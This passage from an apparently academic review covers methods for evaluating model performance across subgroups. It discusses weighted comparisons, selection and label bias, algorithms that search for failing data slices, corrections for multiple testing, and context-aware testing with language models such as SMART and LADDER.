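Pfohl and colleagues first checked these predictions on artificial data, where they knew the true structure. For each kind of shift, they generated 50,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases, with two groups and one input. Controlling for the input, X, removed the gap in average loss only under covariate shift or when X almost revealed the group. Controlling for the label, Y, removed it only under label shift, and only for models that did not use group membership. Controlling for the model's score, R, removed it when the scores satisfied sufficiency. Adding group membership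 as an input generally improved the model's predictions, except in the two situations where controlling for X had removed the gap.

They then used Californian census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 (a dataset of about 950,000 people) and whether a person on a low income had public health insurance (a dataset of about 729,000). They compared six racial and ethnic groups with very different base rates. In the first dataset, 50% of white people and 20% of Hispanic people earned more than $50,000.

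In the income task, differences in inputs such as occupation and education explained much of the variation in performance, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions only slightly. In the insurance task, the inputs generally did not explain the variation, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that people with the same recorded inputs had different chances of public insurance depending on their group. The results do not show why, because nobody knows the causal structure behind these records.

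The smallest group in the income task, labelled "Other", had 8,910 people. Scores from the model without race and ethnicity as an input violated sufficiency for this group. Adding that input did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suspect that the combined model fitted the group poorly because it had so few members.

The gaps were also calculated without the survey weights that make census records represent the population, so their sizes may not hold for California as a whole. In another comparison on census data, *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) changed only the population weights, keeping the records and predictions fixed, and the reported disparity changed.

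### Poor models that pass the test

A T_a of zero does not show that a model is good. Suppose a badly trained model predicts a return for every ambiguous patient, although only 40% of them return. Accuracy falls to 84% in the north and 62% in the south, so the gap grows from 14 to 22 points. But the model makes the same mistakes on similar patients in both areas, so T_a is still zero when the evaluator controls for X. The extra eight points come from a fault that mainly harms patients in the south. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot separate such faults from unavoidable differences, and suggest this problem for future work. An evaluator can train a stronger model on the same inputs and see whether the gap shrinks.

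Inputs that reveal the group cause a different problem. Suppose a is "women" and an X-ray almost always shows whether a patient is male or female. Then P(A = a | X) is close to 1 for women and close to 0 for men. The weighted comparison is then between women and themselves, so T_a will be close to zero however the model performs.

Controlling for the score also has a weakness, because scores can satisfy sufficiency while reflecting little of the relevant information about each patient. Liu and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that assigns everyone the average risk of their group. In our hospital, every northern patient would get a score of 12% and every southern patient 26%. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 20%, the hospital would flag every southern patient, even clear cases with a 5% risk, and no northern patients, not even ambiguous cases with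 a 40% risk.

A bank could use calibrated scores to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine one that predicts default from an applicant's zip code alone, ignoring income and credit history. If black and white applicants in the same zip code default equally often, the scores are calibrated. Yet the bank can refuse creditworthy black applicants because they live in areas with high default rates.

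### When the data themselves are biased

All these comparisons assume that the test data represent the people the model will serve and that the labels record the right outcome. Selection bias breaks the first assumption. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of the cases without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of the cases with the outcome in the first group and 25% in the second. At these rates, a person with a true risk of 40% would appear to have a risk of 29% in the first group and 17% in the second. A model trained on such data could be calibrated for both groups on held-out cases from the same source and still underestimate risk in the full population, especially in the second group.

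Some kinds of selection do less damage. If inclusion depends only on the inputs or the group, the best model that uses both remains calibrated for everyone. If inclusion depends only on the outcome, the scores are wrong but still satisfy sufficiency. The hospital generally cannot tell from the dataset which kind of selection produced it, so it has to find out how patients entered its records. This counts against the evidence reading, under which only sampled test data is evidence.

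Label bias breaks the second assumption. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that used health care costs to decide which patients needed extra help. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes Obermeyer and colleagues' finding that using costs biased the results against Black patients, although the classifiers predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* explains that Black patients had lower costs at the same level of need, probably because of unequal access to care. Correcting the measure would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A disaggregated evaluation of how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

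Label bias can do more harm than a shortage of data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. This affected fairness, measured by differences in recall, considerably more than reducing the group's share of the training data did. Yet according to *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), researchers often acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. Methods that try to remove it depend heavily on a causal model, which researchers usually cannot verify from data.

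The data can sometimes count against a particular explanation. *How to be fair?* (2024) starts with a hypothetical world in which both groups have equal rates of the outcome, then derives which datasets could result from corrupting its labels. Some datasets are unlikely to have arisen this way. But this reasoning depends on the assumption that a fair world would have equal rates, which the dataset cannot establish.

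A more modest approach is to work out how large a bias would have to be to change the conclusion, as *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) does with causal models. In our example, suppose the hospital records only returns to its own wards, and some southern patients go to other hospitals. If it misses 20% of southern patients' returns, the true risk for the ambiguous ones is 50%, not the recorded 40%. If it misses more than 20%, "no return" is no longer the most accurate prediction for them. The hospital can then ask other hospitals whether they treat that many of its former patients.

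### Why an explained gap can still matter

Southern patients receive less accurate predictions whether or not their mix of records explains the gap. How much this harms them depends on what the hospital does with the predictions. A false alarm that leads to a friendly phone call may do no harm, but one that leads to a longer stay could. The harm is plainer in criminal justice, where Chouldechova considers a rule that gives defendants a longer sentence if their score is high. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups equals the extra sentence multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high score adds 12 months and the rates differ by 20 percentage points, those in the group with the higher rate serve an average of 2.4 months more, though they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores", as Kleinberg and colleagues put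 it.

An explained gap may also be avoidable. The Bayes-optimal predictor is the best only for the inputs that someone chose to record. Suppose the hospital starts asking whether patients have help at home, and the answers split the ambiguous patients into two halves with risks of 10% and 70%. The most accurate rule is now right for 80% of ambiguous patients instead of 60%. Accuracy rises to 92% in the north and 86% in the south, and the gap shrinks from 14 points to 6. Someone who had concluded that the original gap merely reflected the patients would have had less reason to look for better data.

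A deeper objection is that controlling for a difference treats it as acceptable. *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* describes a study of emergency surgery in which the estimated disparity between black and white patients fell substantially after researchers adjusted for the hospital. If black patients more often end up in worse hospitals, this adjustment identifies a cause of the unfairness but also removes its effect from the reported figure. The researchers concluded that improving hospital quality might be critical.

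Adjustment can also uncover a disparity. *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* discusses studies of blood pressure in which Black participants are often younger than White ones. Younger adults more often have their blood pressure under control, so a comparison that ignores age can hide the barriers that Black patients face, while comparing people of similar ages reveals them. The choice of control variables therefore helps to define what counts as a disparity, and evaluators have to justify that choice on grounds other than the size of the remaining gap.

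*Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) describes a way to check whether differences in risk factors could explain a performance gap between two groups. The researchers took the ten risk factors whose frequency differed most between the groups. For each factor, they compared the model's performance on the two groups separately among scans with the factor and scans without it. A factor counted as a possible explanation only if the gap shrank and lost statistical significance in both sets. They still judged the gap unfair if the factor was linked to the group through selection bias instead of biology, or if it had nothing to do with cancer risk.

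Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding the weighted comparison to the ordinary breakdown. A hospital that follows this advice would report the 14-point gap, the finding that its southern patients are more often ambiguous, and whatever it knows about why. Whether that inequality is acceptable is a normative judgement, which Pfohl and colleagues leave outside the scope of their work.

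## Searching the data for failing groups that nobody labelled

The hospital could compare its northern and southern patients only because it had recorded where they live. A model may also fail on patients who share a trait missing from the records, or a combination of attributes that nobody thought to check. Researchers have developed algorithms that search test results for slices on which a model does badly. A slice is any subset of the data that a rule or an algorithm picks out, whether or not it matches a recorded attribute. Such a search comes closest to the selection reading, in which the data alone determine what to test.

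### Hidden stratification

A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that differ in appearance and clinical importance. If the test labels do not distinguish them, a model can do badly on one kind while its average score stays high. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019).

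Their main example was a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax also show a drain. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The researchers then labelled the drains in the test set and found an AUROC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure was 0.87, because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. Patients with a drain were already being treated, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

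Reviewing errors works only if the reviewer spots the pattern, which is unlikely for a rare kind of case. A radiologist can instead list the important subtypes in advance and label each case by subtype. Using this method, the researchers found that a model detected 98% of hip fractures overall but only 90% of the subtle ones. But the labelling takes a lot of work, and the list may omit a subtype on which the model fails.

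Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore also tried an algorithm, k-means clustering, which groups similar cases. They applied it to the features that the model had computed from each image and compared error rates between clusters. For pneumothorax, 84% of the images in the low-error cluster showed a drain, against 17% in the high-error cluster. The method failed on X-rays of bones and joints, where metal hardware made abnormal images much easier to recognise but was about equally common in both clusters (26% and 29%).

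### Searching combinations of recorded attributes

When the data form a table, an algorithm can search for slices by combining columns. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, which takes a trained model and a labelled table. Slice Finder first sorts numbers such as age into bands. A slice is a set of conditions, such as "country = Germany and sex = male". The number of possible slices grows quickly as conditions are added. A table with 20 columns and five values per column has 100 slices with one condition, 4,750 with two and 142,500 with three.

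The search starts with single conditions. For each slice S, Slice Finder compares the average loss with that of all the other cases, S′, and computes an effect size:

φ = √2 · (loss_S − loss_S′) / √(σ_S² + σ_S′²)

Here σ² is the variance of the individual losses, so an effect size of 1 means the averages differ by about one standard deviation. If φ exceeds a threshold set by the user, a statistical test checks whether chance could explain the difference. Slices that pass go into the output. The algorithm adds another condition to the remaining slices and repeats the process until it has found as many slices as the user asked for.

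Chung and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The first five slices were:

| Slice | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Married, living with spouse | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Husband | 12,463 | 0.52 |
| Wife | 1,406 | 0.46 |
| Capital gain of $3,103 | 94 | 0.87 |
| Capital gain of $4,386 | 67 | 0.94 |

The list is easy to read, but it doesn't show that the model has a fault. Married people's incomes may be harder to predict from these records, as was the case with the outcomes of the hospital's ambiguous patients. Three of the five slices also contain mostly the same people.

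Slice Finder doesn't look inside a slice that has already passed. If "nursing-home patients" passes, the search will not reach "nursing-home patients with dementia", even if the model does much worse on them. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, avoid this by finding the slices with the highest scores among all possible combinations. Their algorithm does not have to check every one, because adding a condition can only reduce a slice's size and its total error. It can therefore discard a whole branch once no slice in it could score high enough. With n cases in total, the score of a slice is

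α · (error rate in slice / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) · (n / size of slice − 1)

The user chooses α, which sets how much a slice's error rate counts relative to its size. Suppose the hospital's model is wrong on 10% of 10,000 patients and on 18% of a slice of 200. The slice gets a positive score, which SliceLine requires, only if α is above about 0.98. With α at one half, no slice can get a positive score. Slice Finder would give the same slice an effect size of about 0.24, measured by the error rate, which is below the threshold of 0.4 that Chung and colleagues used in several experiments. So a person's choice of settings helps determine which failures appear, even in a search that uses only the data.

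DivExplorer, a method by Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021), reports how far every slice above a minimum size differs from the overall average. Their paper *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* extends the method. DivExplorer can process 100,000 slices in about a dozen seconds. On the COMPAS data, 9% of all defendants who did not reoffend received a high-risk rating. Among men under 25 with more than three prior offences, the figure was 68%. This group probably also has a high rate of reoffending, which tends to raise the false positive rate of any calibrated score.

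### Clustering images by what they show

An X-ray has no columns to combine, and the records that come with it may not help, because clinically important failures do not always match the attributes most readily available to developers (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026). A second family of methods therefore groups cases by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar inputs have similar lists.

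The best-known method of this kind comes from Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*. Its input is a set of images with their correct labels and the model's predictions. Domino converts each image into an embedding z with a network such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. It then assumes that the images come from a fixed number of slices, each with its own typical embedding, mix of labels and mix of predictions, and looks for the slices that maximise

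Σ_i log Σ_j P(j) · P(z_i | j) · P(y_i | j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | j)^γ

P(j) is the share of images in slice j, and the other terms are the probabilities of image i's embedding, label y and prediction ŷ within that slice. Raising γ shifts the slices from grouping images that look alike towards grouping images with the same kind of result, such as false positives.

Since CLIP also computes embeddings for text, Domino can describe its slices in words. It averages the embeddings in a slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class and returns the closest phrase from a list of thousands.

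To test this, the researchers created 1,235 problems with known failing slices. Some slices were rare in the training data, some broke a correlation the model had learned, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found the slice in 36% of the problems, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. It also ranked the correct name for the slice first in about 35% of problems. For real trained models on ordinary photographs, CLIP embeddings did no better than embeddings from a network trained on images alone. When a slice broke a learned correlation, Domino did worse than a baseline that sorted the images into the four cells of the confusion matrix. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool could give users "a false sense of security", since it missed the slice in most of the problems.

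Their main measure used only the ten images that best matched each discovered slice, so a slice of 1,000 images could score perfectly even if only those ten belonged to the true slice. *CB-SLICE* (2026) also measures how much of the whole discovered slice belongs to the true one. Other successors form candidate slices differently. *CASPER* (2026) describes LADDER, which retrieves sentences about attributes that contribute to errors. *GH-ESD* (2025) starts from a hypothesis about what causes errors, grades how strongly each case fits it, and checks whether errors increase with the grade.

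### The search as multiple testing

Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024) argue in *Context-Aware Testing* that every slice an algorithm checks is in effect a statistical hypothesis about the model. If the model performs equally well on 1,000 slices, an algorithm that tests each at the 5% level will produce about 50 false alarms on average. If the tests are two-sided, about half of these will be slices where the model seems better than average. Overlap between slices does not change the expected number of false alarms, but it makes them occur in clusters that can look like a consistent pattern.

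A Bonferroni correction prevents most false alarms by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, but it also makes real failures harder to detect. Suppose overall accuracy is 90% and the model's true accuracy on a slice of 200 patients is 82%. If z is the number of standard errors needed for significance, the chance of detecting the failure is approximately

Φ((0.90 − 0.82 − z · √(0.90 · 0.10 / 200)) / √(0.82 · 0.18 / 200))

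where Φ is again the cumulative standard normal distribution.

| Correction | z | Measured accuracy must be below | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | 85.8% | 92% |
| For 20 tests | 3.02 | 83.6% | 72% |
| For 1,000 tests | 4.06 | 81.4% | 41% |

This is the main statistical argument for limiting the number of slices, for example by choosing them with prior knowledge of the problem. However, a wide search reduces the chance of detecting a large failing group much less than that of detecting a small one. With about 480 patients in the slice instead of 200, the chance of detection after a correction for 1,000 tests would again be 92%. After a correction for a million tests, about 740 patients would be enough for the same chance.

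Ranking slices from worst to best is risky without a correction, because the worst of 1,000 harmless slices of 200 patients will typically have a measured accuracy of about 83%, close to that of the slice that really fails. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely in their setting, because SliceLine ignores small slices, returns only a few and leaves people to inspect them. Their argument is reasonable for very large datasets. By default, a slice must contain at least 1% of the data, which is 10,000 cases in a dataset of a million, and the worst of 1,000 harmless slices of that size would score about 89%. In a dataset of 10,000 cases, the minimum is only 100, and the few slices returned are those that chance has affected most.

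Pastor and colleagues report a t-value for each slice but describe no correction for multiple testing. The t-value for young men with more than three prior offences is 6.1, high enough to remain significant after a correction for 1,000 tests. The slice with the third-largest difference in false positive rate has a t-value of 3.8, which is too low to remain significant after the same correction.

### Controlling false discoveries and checking on fresh data

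Bonferroni is strict because it aims to avoid even one false alarm. Users of a slice search may accept a few if most of the reported slices are real. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported slices. It sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 · k/m, and reports the first k slices. Suppose 50 of 1,000 slices have a true accuracy of 82% and the others 90%, again with 200 patients in each. The expected results are roughly:

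| Method | Failing slices found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 46 | 48 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 35 | 2 |
| Bonferroni | 21 | Almost none |

The procedure helps because many slices fail. If only one of the thousand did, the chance of finding it would be little better than with the Bonferroni correction.

Slice Finder uses a related method called α-investing, because the number of slices it will test isn't known in advance. The method starts with an error budget. Each test uses some or all of that budget, and each statistically significant result adds to it. Slice Finder tests large slices first and uses the whole budget each time, on the assumption that real failures will appear early. This is plausible for large failing groups, but less so for small ones, which are the hardest to detect from an average.

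Another remedy is to use the search to find suspect slices and then test those on fresh data. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) presents subgroup search as exploration instead of hypothesis testing. Thirteen data scientists who tried its tool particularly valued finding variables they had not expected to matter. If the hospital tests only the 20 worst-looking of 1,000 slices on a new sample, it needs to correct for 20 tests instead of 1,000. With another 200 patients from the failing slice, it has about a 65% chance of shortlisting the slice and confirming the failure. But if it has no new data and splits its existing 200 patients in half, the chance falls to about 27%, lower than the 41% from testing every slice once with a Bonferroni correction. The second half still gives an estimate of the model's accuracy on the slice that the search has not distorted.

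These methods help check whether a group's poor results are due to chance, but not whether the group is relevant. In an example from Rauba and colleagues, a search of prostate cancer data might find a group defined by eye colour and height. New data could confirm that the model does worse on these patients without showing why, or whether anyone should act on it.

### Fifteen groups in 223,228 chest X-rays

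Bissoto and colleagues tested slice discovery on 223,228 chest X-rays, using the enlarged-heart detection model whose results by race appeared earlier. A simplified version of Domino sorted the images into 15 groups, using CLIP embeddings and the model's predictions but not the correct labels. The researchers formed the groups on 22,263 validation images, measured performance on separate test images and applied a Bonferroni correction, so chance is unlikely to explain their main results.

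Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups, and from 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded attributes. Some of the discovered groups were:

| Group | Main characteristics | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Positive predictions | 61% | 98% | 2% | 0.67 |
| A10 | Positive predictions, pacemakers | 76% | 77% | 76% | 0.87 |
| A9 | Women, support devices, positive predictions | 77% | 59% | 83% | 0.81 |
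| A0 | Men with a high body mass index | 89% | 10% | 95% | 0.77 |
| All images | | 87% | 47% | 94% | 0.86 |

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of healthy hearts that the model correctly cleared.

The model called nearly every image in group A5 positive. Any group made up only of a model's positive predictions will have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, however good the model is. The accuracy in such a group is the share of its patients who have the condition, which in A5 was about 61%. Judging by the overall figures, about 15% of all images showed an enlarged heart, and roughly 58% of the model's positive predictions were right. So the model was about as accurate on A5 as on a random selection of its positive predictions. Its precision already shows that it raises many false alarms.

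The low AUROC in A5, the only significant AUROC gap in the study, may also result partly from how the group was formed. Cases are harder to rank correctly when they all have high scores. For example, a perfectly calibrated model with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an AUROC of 0.83 overall but 0.72 among cases with scores above 0.5.

Two further results suggest that the predictions largely created the group. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a network trained on biomedical images, they found almost the same group, with 61% accuracy, 96% sensitivity and 10% specificity, although many of the other groups changed. In an earlier study, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) varied γ, the weight on the predictions. The accuracy gap grew as γ increased, and at high values the groups became less coherent. They chose 10, just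 before coherence fell sharply. For skin lesions they used 50 and found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions with only 5% accuracy. The model must have classified at least 95% of the benign lesions as malignant, so this group too consisted almost entirely of positive predictions.

Differences in prevalence, the share of patients with the condition, could produce most of the spread in accuracy even without A5's unusual error rates. Enlarged hearts made up between 8% and 61% of the images in the discovered groups, but only 10% to 24% in the recorded ones. If sensitivity and specificity were the same everywhere, accuracy would be

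0.47 · prevalence + 0.94 · (1 − prevalence)

This gives 90% for the group with the lowest prevalence and 65% for the group with the highest, close to the observed range. Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge that prevalence may explain part of the spread, but note that sensitivity and specificity, which do not depend on prevalence, also varied. However, both depend on the predictions, which helped to define the groups. Without A5, accuracy ranges from 76% to 92%, a gap of 16 points, compared with 14 points for the recorded attributes.

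Comparing each group with other images that have similar scores would be fairer, and the weighted comparison that Pfohl and colleagues proposed for recorded subgroups could do this. If enlarged hearts were less common in A5 than in other images with equally high scores, the model would be overconfident about something specific to that group. The researchers could also repeat the search with γ set to zero, so that the groups depend only on how the images look.

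The descriptions of the groups also need checking. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients with A0's characteristics for manual review, because the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts in A0. But sensitivity was 47% among morbidly obese patients and 48% among men, about the same as for all patients. The model may still do worse on men with a high body mass index, but A0 contains only some of these men, so the hospital should measure sensitivity in all of them before sending them for manual review.

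Group A10 is a more promising find. The researchers noticed many pacemakers in its images, which the dataset's ordinary records did not mention. They then retrained the model to do better on A10, without using any pacemaker labels, and tested it on images that other researchers had checked for pacemakers. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on the pacemaker cases. Only 200 test images had been checked, so the improvement could be due to chance. Labelling pacemakers in the remaining test images would settle whether it is.

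## Using knowledge of the problem to choose what to test

A slice search treats every column in the hospital's records alike. A doctor would start with a suspicion, perhaps about patients who have several illnesses at once, and would not think to check patients with even record numbers. Rauba and colleagues argue that testers should use this kind of knowledge. They criticise data-only testing, in which the available dataset alone determines which slices to examine. Their alternative, context-aware testing, has the tester use knowledge of the problem to choose slices and then check them against data.

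This directly challenges the selection reading but not the evidence reading, because sampled data are still used to test whether each suspicion was right.

### The charges against data-only testing

Rauba and colleagues argue that data-only testing raises false alarms, misses real failures and reports slices that mean nothing in practice. The first two problems come from testing many slices, and more data would reduce them, but meaningless slices would remain even with unlimited data. *Beyond Metadata* makes a similar criticism about medical images, where the groups an algorithm discovers may be hard to interpret clinically.

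The researchers also count ordinary subgroup reports as data-only testing. This goes too far, because people often use knowledge of the problem to choose the subgroups, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. The criticisms of data-only testing apply much better to automated slice searches.

Formally, context-aware testing has two parts. A sampling mechanism π takes some context c, a dataset D and a number m, and returns m slices that are likely to contain meaningful failures:

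π(c, D, m) = {S_1, …, S_m}

For each slice S, the tester then checks whether the model's expected loss μ differs from its expected loss overall:

H₀: μ_S = μ_D against H₁: μ_S ≠ μ_D

The context can be a description that the user writes or the meaning of the column names. A failure is meaningful if it is statistically significant and practically relevant, although the definition doesn't include a formula for relevance. The definition also doesn't require a language model, so a radiologist's list of fracture subtypes would qualify, as would a doctor's suspicion about patients who go home on a Friday.

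Companies already use knowledge of the problem to monitor their models, but not systematically. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of monitoring that draws on context. It reports that engineers typically write rules based on their own judgement, such as an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%, and often record these rules only in chat messages or personal notes.

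### How SMART works

SMART, which Rauba and colleagues built for tabular data, uses a language model (GPT-4 in the main experiments) as its source of knowledge. It works in four steps.

The language model receives a description of the task, the column names and a summary of the cases that the tested model got right and wrong in the training data. It then lists groups on which the tested model may do badly and gives a reason for each. For a healthcare dataset, it suggested elderly patients, because age-related illnesses might make their outcomes harder to predict.

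SMART then turns each hypothesis into a rule a computer can apply, such as "age 72 or over". It can get the cutoff from the language model or use a decision tree to find the cutoff that produces the largest difference in accuracy.

The third step is "self-falsification", a name inspired by the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses. SMART compares the model's accuracy on each slice with its overall accuracy and drops the suspicions that the data do not support:

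| Suspected group | Rule | Accuracy gap | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly patients | Age 72 or over | 19.4 points | Under 0.001 | Supported |
| Patients with several other illnesses | Two or more | 2.7 points | 0.90 | Not supported |
| Patients under observation instead of immediate treatment | Recorded treatment | 20.0 points | Under 0.001 | Supported |

A language model's justification for suspecting a group is weak evidence that the tested model will fail on that group. The suspicions about elderly patients and patients with several illnesses sound equally reasonable, and the language model justified them in much the same way, so it took data to distinguish them. GPT-4 can also justify opposite suspicions. Its ten suggestions for a prostate cancer model included patients with high and low Gleason scores (a measure of how aggressive a tumour is) and patients with stage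 1 and stage 4 cancer.

Finally, the language model writes a report. The published sample shows why a hospital should read the figures before the recommendations. It lists patients with low levels of a blood marker as a supported failure, but the accuracy gap is only one percentage point, which is statistically significant because the slice contains 7,749 patients. The recommendations also include a warning about decreased performance on patients with a high Gleason score. SMART had marked this suspicion as unsupported, and the tested model was about 9 points more accurate on those 94 patients.

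Letting the data choose the cutoff also weakens the claim that context keeps the number of tests small. If the decision tree considers every age from 50 to 90, it makes dozens of overlapping comparisons, and one can look significant by chance even if age is unrelated to the model's performance. SMART still counts this as one hypothesis. The usual remedy is to check the chosen slice on new data, as the researchers did in their main comparison.

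### Irrelevant columns

To measure false alarms, Rauba and colleagues added columns of random values to five datasets on loans, breast cancer, diabetes, reoffending and student results. They counted how often the reported slices used these columns. The data-only searches used them often, and more often as more were added, while SMART consistently avoided them.

This is an advantage, but the test is easier for a system that can reject a column by its name. A harder test would put random values under a plausible heading, such as "number of previous admissions". The language model would probably suggest that column, and the data check would have to reject it.

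A further experiment used only random data, with the task of predicting loan default from five unrelated columns, one of them annual rainfall. Four of the five data-only searches each reported 20 slices, the maximum allowed, and SMART reported none. SMART has a feasibility check, which uses the language model to assess beforehand whether the columns could be related to the outcome. The researchers added a second round of reflection because the first answers tended to be too optimistic, giving as an example the idea that rainfall might be linked to loan default through geography. A bank that lends to farmers would have good reason to test that idea. The check that prevents false alarms can therefore also rule out a real failure before any data are examined.

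### The prostate cancer comparison

In the main comparison, each method searched British prostate cancer records for the slice with the largest difference in accuracy. The researchers then measured that difference on separate test data. The average results over five runs, for a logistic regression model and for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, were:

| Method | Gap, logistic regression | Gap, XGBoost |
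|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| SliceLine | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Autostrat | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Pysubgroup | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| SMART without the data check | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| DivExplorer | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Slice Finder | 0.01 | 0.00 |

SMART found the largest gaps, but without the data check it found a gap of only 0.17 for logistic regression. Three of the data-only searches found larger gaps, so context alone was not enough to beat them. In another set of runs, GPT-4 without the data check found a gap of 0.10, while the older GPT-3.5 found 0.23.

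Rauba and colleagues credit the data check for the difference between the two versions of SMART. But the full system also searches the data for the cutoff with the largest gap, while the reduced version uses the cutoff suggested by the language model. The comparison does not show how much each change contributed, though both make the full system use the data more.

SMART's lead over the other methods may also come partly from how it handles numerical columns. Many slice searches expect categories. When the researchers divided three numerical columns, including age, into ten bands each, SliceLine's gap for logistic regression fell from 0.26 to 0.09. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) presents a data-only search that handles numerical columns directly, which would make it a fairer comparison. SMART's lead was also smaller for two neural networks designed for tables. On American records, SMART found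 a gap of 0.28 for one of them and SliceLine found 0.23, while both found 0.17 for the other.

All these gaps are absolute values, so a slice where the model does unusually well counts as much as one where it fails. Reporting the sign would fix this, but even a large negative gap may mean only that some patients are harder to predict, as Pfohl and colleagues pointed out for recorded subgroups.

Using context to choose slices worked better than searching the data alone when the model was applied in another country. The researchers trained a model on British records, then counted how many of ten proposed slices had performance significantly different from the average on American records. After a Bonferroni correction, the count was 8.35 for SMART, with or without its data check, and 5.95 for the best data-only search. With GPT-3.5, SMART did better without the data check (8.25 against 7.15).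 This makes sense if older patients are hard to predict in both countries, but the best age cutoff for British patients is wrong for American ones. The count puts some rival methods at a disadvantage, such as Autostrat, which appears to return a single slice and so could not score above one.

### Planted failures and ethnic bias

Real data do not show how many failures a method has missed. Rauba and colleagues therefore simulated people with five attributes (gender, race, age, income and education), trained a model to predict reoffending, and replaced some of its predictions for chosen groups with random ones. Over 20 runs, the methods missed these shares of the damaged groups:

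| Method | One group damaged | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0% | 5% | 38% |
| DivExplorer | 5% | 40% | 72% |
| SliceLine | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Pysubgroup | 65% | 75% | 68% |
| Autostrat | 75% | 88% | 92% |

With one damaged group, SMART and DivExplorer differ by a single run out of 20. With two or three, SMART's lead is substantial. However, the data had only five columns, all of them attributes that a language model readily names when asked where a model may be unfair, and SMART's standard prompt mentions societal bias as a possible cause. The experiment therefore shows that SMART finds failures of an expected kind, but testing whether it finds unexpected ones would require planting failures in columns that the language model tends to ignore.

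Prejudices in a language model's training data might also make it more likely to single out some groups than others. To check this, the researchers randomised some of the predictions for either white or black people. When they randomised 1% of a group's predictions, SMART named the right group 78% of the time, whichever group it was, and the wrong one 15% or 16% of the time. When they randomised 5% or more, it was right at least 98% of the time. The similar results for the two groups suggest that SMART was not biased against either.

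The result is reassuring about wrong suspicions, which data can correct, but less so about groups that the language model never lists, since no later step can add them. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out bias. The list also depends on which language model writes it. Four smaller open models suggested between 40% and 80% of the factors that GPT-4 did. All these models are now old, and stronger ones would probably write better lists.

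SMART also needs meaningful column names. In a test with the names hidden, the language model could only guess, for example that the tested model might fail on "feature_4" if that column represented gender, and the gaps SMART found on two prostate cancer datasets became smaller. Many tables have clear headings, but a hospital whose database uses internal codes would have to translate them before using SMART.

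### Extending the idea to images and text

An X-ray has no column names, so a language model needs another source of context. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses captions and radiology reports. It computes the difference between the average embeddings of correctly classified and misclassified images, then retrieves the sentences that best match that difference. For a model that detects collapsed lungs, many of these sentences mention chest tubes. LADDER gives the sentences, but not the images, to a language model, which generates the hypothesis that the classifier relies on the tubes. LADDER then checks whether the error rate is higher on the images that least resemble descriptions of a tube.

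On medical images, the slices that LADDER identified were about 50% more precise than those of Domino and another clustering method. Some of this success may come from recall, since Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had described the chest-drain problem in 2019 and their description could have been in the training data of GPT-4o, the language model used. A test on artificial images is better evidence that LADDER can find problems that haven't already been described. In one class, a yellow box was always to the left of a red one, while in the other the boxes were placed randomly. LADDER used the captions to identify that the classifier relied on the boxes' positions.

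Ghosh and colleagues criticise an earlier system, HiBug, for asking a language model about likely failures without showing it any text from the data, which led to superficial suggestions. Its successor, *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), shows a multimodal model pairs of images from the data and asks which attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image distinguish them. The model then labels every image, and an algorithm searches the combinations of labels.

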